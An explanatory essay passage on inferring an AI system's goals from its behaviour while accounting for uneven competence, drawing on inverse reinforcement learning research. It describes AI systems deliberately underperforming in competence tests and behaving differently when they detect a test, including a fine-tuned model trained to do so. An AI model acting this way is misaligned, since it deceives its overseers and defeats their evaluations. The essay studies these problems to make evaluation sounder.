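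This formula is harder to apply to longer tasks. The METR curve gives Opus 4.5 a 43% chance of success at an eight-hour task, which would imply a negative β, as though the model preferred to fail. This happens because a programming task has far more than two possible outcomes, and most of them are failures. The version of the formula for K options requires counting the alternatives, which nobody can do. It is better to use the probability of success directly and to estimate separately how often a system without the goal would produce the same result.

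A predicted probability can also reflect the observer's ignorance instead of the system's randomness. A 90% forecast of success might mean that the system slips one time in ten at this input, or that it always succeeds at nine out of ten inputs like this one and always fails at the tenth. The difference matters only when the system attempts the same input more than once. Suppose it fails ten times in a row. If its slips are independent, as β implies, the failures favour the hypothesis that it is indifferent and flips a coin over the hypothesis that it wants to succeed, by about 10 million to 1. If a system that wants to succeed instead fails consistently at one input in ten, the same failures favour wanting success by about 100 to 1, because a coin would rarely land the same way ten times. But an indifferent system that settles ties by a fixed habit would also fail consistently, so the observer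 should treat the ten failures as little more evidence than one.

This also matters for Gans's model, where the system gives the same interpolated answer every time it is given the same input. Its error at that input is therefore systematic, and the variance describes how uncertain we are about that error.

Converting p to β also assumes that the system was trying when the observer measured p. Suppose its real β is 4, but during the tests it tries only half of the time and otherwise picks at random. It will succeed 74% of the time, and the observer will estimate a β of 1.05. If it behaves the same way later, its performance will match the estimate, and the observer will conclude that it is doing its best. Predicting success more accurately cannot remove this error, because difficulty curves, demand profiles and probes are all fitted to the same successes and failures. A probe trained on a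 system that sometimes holds back may even become more accurate by detecting when the system does so, and the observer would then mistake those inputs for hard ones.

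## Inferring the goal with the estimates and checking the result

An observer who has measured a system's competence can use that measurement in Bayes' rule to infer the system's goal. The simplest way is to treat the best estimate of β in each domain as exact. This is risky because competence tests are often short, and an error in β can change the odds on a goal a hundredfold. Averaging over all the values of β consistent with the test results is safer.

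### Averaging over competence

The combined formula is

P(goal | behaviour, tests) ∝ P(goal) × sum over β of P(β | tests) × P(behaviour | goal, β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer computes the right side for each goal and rescales the results to add up to 1. β is the set of competence values, one for each domain or input. P(β | tests) is the probability of those values given the results of separate tests in which nobody disputes the goal.

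Suppose the observer gives the invented system ten extra choices like those in domain B, with a clear instruction to pick the better option, and it gets nine right. The best estimate of its success rate is 90%, or β = 2.2. If the observer treats this estimate as exact, the system's record of 12 right out of 20 in B gives odds of about 340 to 1 for H2 (that the system is indifferent to B) over H1 (that it wants success there).

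But a system with a success rate of 70% would also get nine out of ten right about one time in eight, and at that rate the record in B hardly favours either hypothesis. If the observer treats every rate from 50% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, updates on the ten test results and then averages over the rates, the odds for H2 fall to about 4 to 1. With 90 right out of 100, there would be less doubt about competence and the odds would be about 70 to 1.

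Robots that predict where people will walk already use this kind of calculation. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shopper heading for one of several items, with a β of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The robot keeps a probability for every pair of item and β, and updates them all by Bayes' rule after each step the shopper takes. It predicts the next step by averaging over all the pairs. Adding up the probabilities of the pairs that share an item gives the probability that the shopper wants that item.

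A few values of β are often enough. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) reports that about ten values did significantly better than one fixed value. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) applies the same sum to what a person believes about a robot, so an observer can average over possible beliefs as well as possible levels of competence.

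These robots learn β from the same movements that reveal the goal, which works because one β covers the whole walk. When each domain has its own β, the choices reveal only the product of competence and caring, so β has to be estimated from separate tests, as P(β | tests). The disputed behaviour still affects the estimate of competence if H1 is true, because 12 out of 20 suggests that the test result of nine out of ten was lucky. If H2 is true, the behaviour is not evidence about competence.

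*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses the inferred β to measure how far a robot should trust its interpretation of what a person wants. A similar check works for AI systems. If tests put β at 4 in B but the disputed behaviour fits the supposed goal only with β = 0.4, then either the competence shown in the tests did not carry over to the disputed behaviour or the system has a different goal, perhaps one not on the observer's list.

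The formula also uses the same P(β | tests) for every goal, which assumes that the system tried its best in the tests regardless of its goal. If a candidate goal would give the system a reason to hold back, the observer needs a separate distribution for that goal, with more weight on high competence.

### How accurate the model of behaviour must be

Averaging does not help if all the values of β are wrong, or if the errors are not random slips. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much an error in the assumed model of behaviour can distort the inferred reward, and proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

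The discouraging result is for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues can construct an agent that behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are best if its reward parameter is near 0, and high numbers are best if the parameter is near 1. The agent's parameter is near 0, but it enormously overvalues a tiny range of numbers at the top. The range is so narrow that the agent almost never picks from it, so its overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts. An observer who sees one of these rare choices will conclude that the parameter is near 1.

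Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the agent's bias has to fall on exactly the actions the observer sees. It cannot happen in this form when there are only two options. Language models are a less reassuring case, because they have a vast number of possible outputs and can behave oddly on a few of them. The odd behaviour would still have to appear in the observer's data and point towards the wrong goal.

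The encouraging result is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average model error)

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the agent does and what the model predicts for an agent with the true reward. It is averaged over the states the agent visits, so mistakes about tasks the agent never faces do not count.

The limit holds only under a condition called log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability in a given state, plotted against the reward parameter, must curve downwards everywhere by at least the amount c. As the parameter rises, the action may therefore become more likely and then less likely, but once its probability starts to fall, it cannot rise again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better.

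Hong and colleagues show that this can fail in a grid of only nine squares. From the centre, moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A competent agent would therefore stop moving up as the parameter rose and later start again.

### Whether uneven competence meets the condition

Using different values of β in different domains does not by itself break the condition. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, the curve bends downwards by β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of success, and this amount is positive for any positive β.

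However, c is much smaller where competence is low. If success is worth between 0 and 1 to the invented system, c is 0.28 in domain A (β = 4) and 0.059 in domain B (β = 0.5). The factor 2/c is then about 7 in A and 34 in B, so the same model error allows almost five times as much squared error in B.

Suppose β is really 0.5 in B and the observer assumes 1. The model error is 0.028, which guarantees that the squared error in the value of success is at most 0.95. The actual squared error is 0.25, because the observer infers a value of 0.5 instead of 1. The squared error could never exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing in this case.

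In some cases there is no guarantee. If the system fails on an input regardless of its goal, its behaviour there does not depend on its reward, so c is 0. The condition must hold in every state, so it also fails if the observer assigns a separate value to success in each domain, because choices in A do not depend on the value of success in B. The observer can avoid this second problem by applying the limit to each domain separately.

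Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would single out one reward if the observer had the correct model. This assumption leaves out the problem of distinguishing what a system is bad at from what it doesn't care about, which the observer must already have solved.

Hong and colleagues simulated agents that were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The closer the assumed model was to the real behaviour, the smaller the error in the inferred reward. But each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, and none involved a language model. The researchers warn that anyone who relies on the limit when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad result without knowing it.

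### Underestimating and overestimating competence

When the observer is unsure about β, a low guess usually does less harm than a high one. An appendix to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this directly in small grid worlds. The researchers simulated demonstrators with four values of β, so that their behavior ranged from nearly random to nearly perfect. They ran their method, QVIRL, on each demonstrator, assuming each of the four values in turn. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations.

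They compared how much probability QVIRL and the demonstrator gave to the best action in situations QVIRL had not seen. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less rational than it was. With more demonstrations, the results depended more on getting β right, but a slight underestimate still appeared safer than an overestimate. The test measured how well QVIRL predicted actions, which is not quite the same as finding the right goal. The demonstrators' errors were also all Boltzmann slips.

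Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations. To explain it, they prove that as the assumed β rises, the observer concentrates probability on fewer rewards. If the agent has made mistakes, the observer becomes confident in rewards that fit those mistakes.

The running example shows how lopsided the effect can be. Suppose H1 is true and β is really 0.5 in B. The second column of the table gives the odds from the actual record of 12 out of 20. The third gives the average number of choices needed to move from even odds to 20 to 1 for H1.

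| β the observer assumes in B | Odds from the 20 choices | Choices needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 to 1 for H1 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 for H1 | 99 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 for H2 | about 1,300 |
| 2 | about 107 to 1 for H2 | more choices favour H2 |

Halving the assumed β makes the observer about a third slower to reach the right answer. Doubling it makes the observer 13 times slower, and quadrupling it leads to the wrong answer. Any positive β below the true value would eventually lead to the right answer, but once the assumed β is slightly more than twice the true value, more data move the observer further from it.

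A low guess only protects against concluding that a system lacks a goal it has. Suppose instead that the system has β = 4 in B and is indifferent to success. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 will still get odds of 1.5 to 1 that it wants success, because a low β makes failures likely even for a system that does. Someone looking for systems that underperform on purpose should therefore worry more about underestimating competence.

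### Testing goals where the system is competent

An observer needs far fewer choices to infer a goal where the system's competence is high. If H1 is true and the observer knows β, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about five choices on average at β = 4, but about 99 at β = 0.5. The observer should therefore test a goal on tasks that the system does well.

Sometimes the observer can do this by changing the form of the test. Ghosal and colleagues compared learning what a person wants by watching them do a task with asking them to choose between two ways of doing it. Demonstrations were more informative when β was high, and comparisons when it was low. A clumsy demonstrator can take many actions that reveal little about the goal, whereas the observer can pick a comparison in which either answer is informative.

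Similarly, an AI system that is bad at a long task may reveal more about its goal by choosing between two finished results. In domain B, the observer could offer the system a reliable tool that makes the choice for it. If the system wants to succeed and can easily see what the tool does, it should use the tool nearly every time.

An algorithm can also help choose the tests. In one experiment, QVIRL chose the starting positions for further demonstrations of Lunar Lander and did substantially better than with random positions. But QVIRL was given the demonstrators' true β. Ghosal and colleagues show that a wrong β can lead a robot to ask the wrong questions as well as misinterpret the answers. In their study of seven people, fitting β to each person helped most when the robot also chose what to ask.

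Testing a system only where it is competent leaves its goals elsewhere unknown. H1 and H2 agree about A, so even a million perfect choices there would not help the observer decide between them. If the observer believes there is an 80% chance that the system wants the same thing in both domains, that 80% is an assumption the observer cannot check with results from A.

A system's goals and competence could vary together. It may be weak in B because its training covered B poorly, and the same training may have given it no clear goal there. The observer then needs to test the system in B itself, even if evidence there is hard to get.

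### Checking the result

The first check is whether the inferred goal predicts behaviour that the observer did not use to infer it. The observer can fit the model to part of the record, predict the rest, and compare the predictions with those from rival goals and from indifference. This exposes models that are too flexible. For example, a model with a freely fitted β for every choice makes no prediction about a new choice.

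A model can lead to good play without describing the demonstrator's choices well, so matching a system's success is not a sufficient check. On the video game Pong, QVIRL and an earlier method called IQ-Learn learned from the same kind of demonstrations and played about equally well, with average scores of 19.7 and 20.0. But QVIRL predicted the demonstrator's unseen actions better, with a log-likelihood of −2.1 compared with −12.4 for IQ-Learn. The two log-likelihoods were calculated slightly differently, but the gap is large.

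New choices of the same kind cannot distinguish low competence from weak preference, so the observer also has to predict behaviour in a situation where the two would lead the system to act differently.

An easier version of the task is one such situation. Suppose the observer makes the choices in B so clear that any system that is trying has β = 4. A system that values success at 1 will now be right 98% of the time. One that already had β = 4 but values success at only 0.125 will stay at 62%, and an indifferent one at 50%. If a system's success rate does not improve, inability is a poor explanation for its original failures.

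The same check can also provide evidence that a system has an unexpected goal. In the grid-world experiments, the model sometimes still went for the key after the researchers removed the door and made the task easier, so difficulty alone does not explain the detours. The easier version must not hint at the answer or change the stakes, since the system might then succeed for a different reason.

The observer should also repeat the inference with different competence estimates and find where the conclusion changes. For the record of 12 out of 20 in B, the odds shift from favoring H1 to favoring H2 when the assumed success rate passes 69%, and they reach 20 to 1 for H2 at 84%. If the competence tests leave both 62% and 84% possible, the observer cannot tell whether the system is indifferent.

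Evidence from inside the system can help explain the remaining failures. If a probe finds the right option in the activations when the system picks the wrong one, the failure may not come from ignorance. If the activations instead represent the situation wrongly, as they seemed to for many of the wrong moves in the grid world, the system may have been pursuing the right goal with a false belief.

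Such evidence is especially useful for language models because both their beliefs and their goals are uncertain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and so infer what it believes from what it does. We cannot assume this works for a language model. When a model that only talks contradicts itself, there may also be no other action to show which statement it believes. The paper suggests studying models that act, such as coding agents, whose actions might contradict what they say.

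### Whether behaviour alone can suffice

Researchers disagree about whether all these checks on behaviour could ever establish a system's goal without evidence from inside the system. Arghal and colleagues argue that they could not, because consistent failure may come from a lack of capability, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, when this serves its goal. Measuring competence separately helps with the first problem but not the second, since the system could also underperform on purpose in the competence tests.

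Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises the second argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. He considers systems whose behaviour can depend on any signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, such as the style of the prompts. Two such systems may behave identically in every test but differently in ordinary use. Passing the tests therefore doesn't establish which goal a system has, because systems with very different goals may also pass.

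To show that such a system can exist, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave differently depending on whether it was openly being tested. It complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of a test, but less reliably when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to produce this difference. Because he trained the model to behave this way, the experiment does not show how often other models do.

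Behavioural tests are still useful under Santos-Grueiro's result, because they can find violations and show how a system behaves under the tested conditions. His proof depends on the system's ability to detect a test, so observers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to tell apart from ordinary use. But they can never be sure that they have removed every signal.

Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour is enough, in principle, to identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments the agent acts in. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, always maximises its reward, and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models. Uneven competence contradicts at least the last two.

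A more practical defence of behavioural evidence is that people often attribute goals to a system to predict what it will do. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters, choosing between them may not be important. If they predict different behaviour in some situation, the observer can test the system in it, but only if the observer can think of that situation and recreate it without the system noticing.

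Internal evidence also depends partly on behaviour. To train a probe to detect a goal, researchers need examples where they already know the system's goal, and they will often have inferred it by watching the system. Probes for beliefs are easier to check because researchers can know the relevant facts, such as where the walls are in a grid world.

If the observer has measured the system's competence and found it high, behaviour can therefore be enough to choose between a few named goals under conditions like those tested. Behaviour cannot support a confident claim about what the system will do when it recognises that nobody is testing it. Evidence from inside the system might eventually help with that, but the probes described so far are better at recovering beliefs and plans than at identifying goals.

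### What a report of an attribution should state

Anyone who reports that a system has a particular goal should state:

- the goal, the rival goals they compared it with, and how likely they considered each one beforehand
- the behaviour they used, including the model, its harness and the instructions
- how they measured competence, on which tasks, and why they expect it to carry over
- the odds after averaging over the uncertainty in competence, and the level of competence at which the conclusion would change
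- which checks they made and which ones the attribution failed
- the domains and conditions to which the claim applies

Suppose the observer tests the invented system on 100 further choices in B, with a clear instruction to succeed, and it gets 62 right. From the record in B, the observer could then report odds of about 1.4 to 1 that the system wants success there rather than being indifferent. The report should add that the odds would favour indifference if the system could really succeed more than 69% of the time, and that its perfect record in A is no evidence about what it wants in B. It should also state whether anyone has tried an easier version of B, where about five choices could be enough to settle the question at β = 4.
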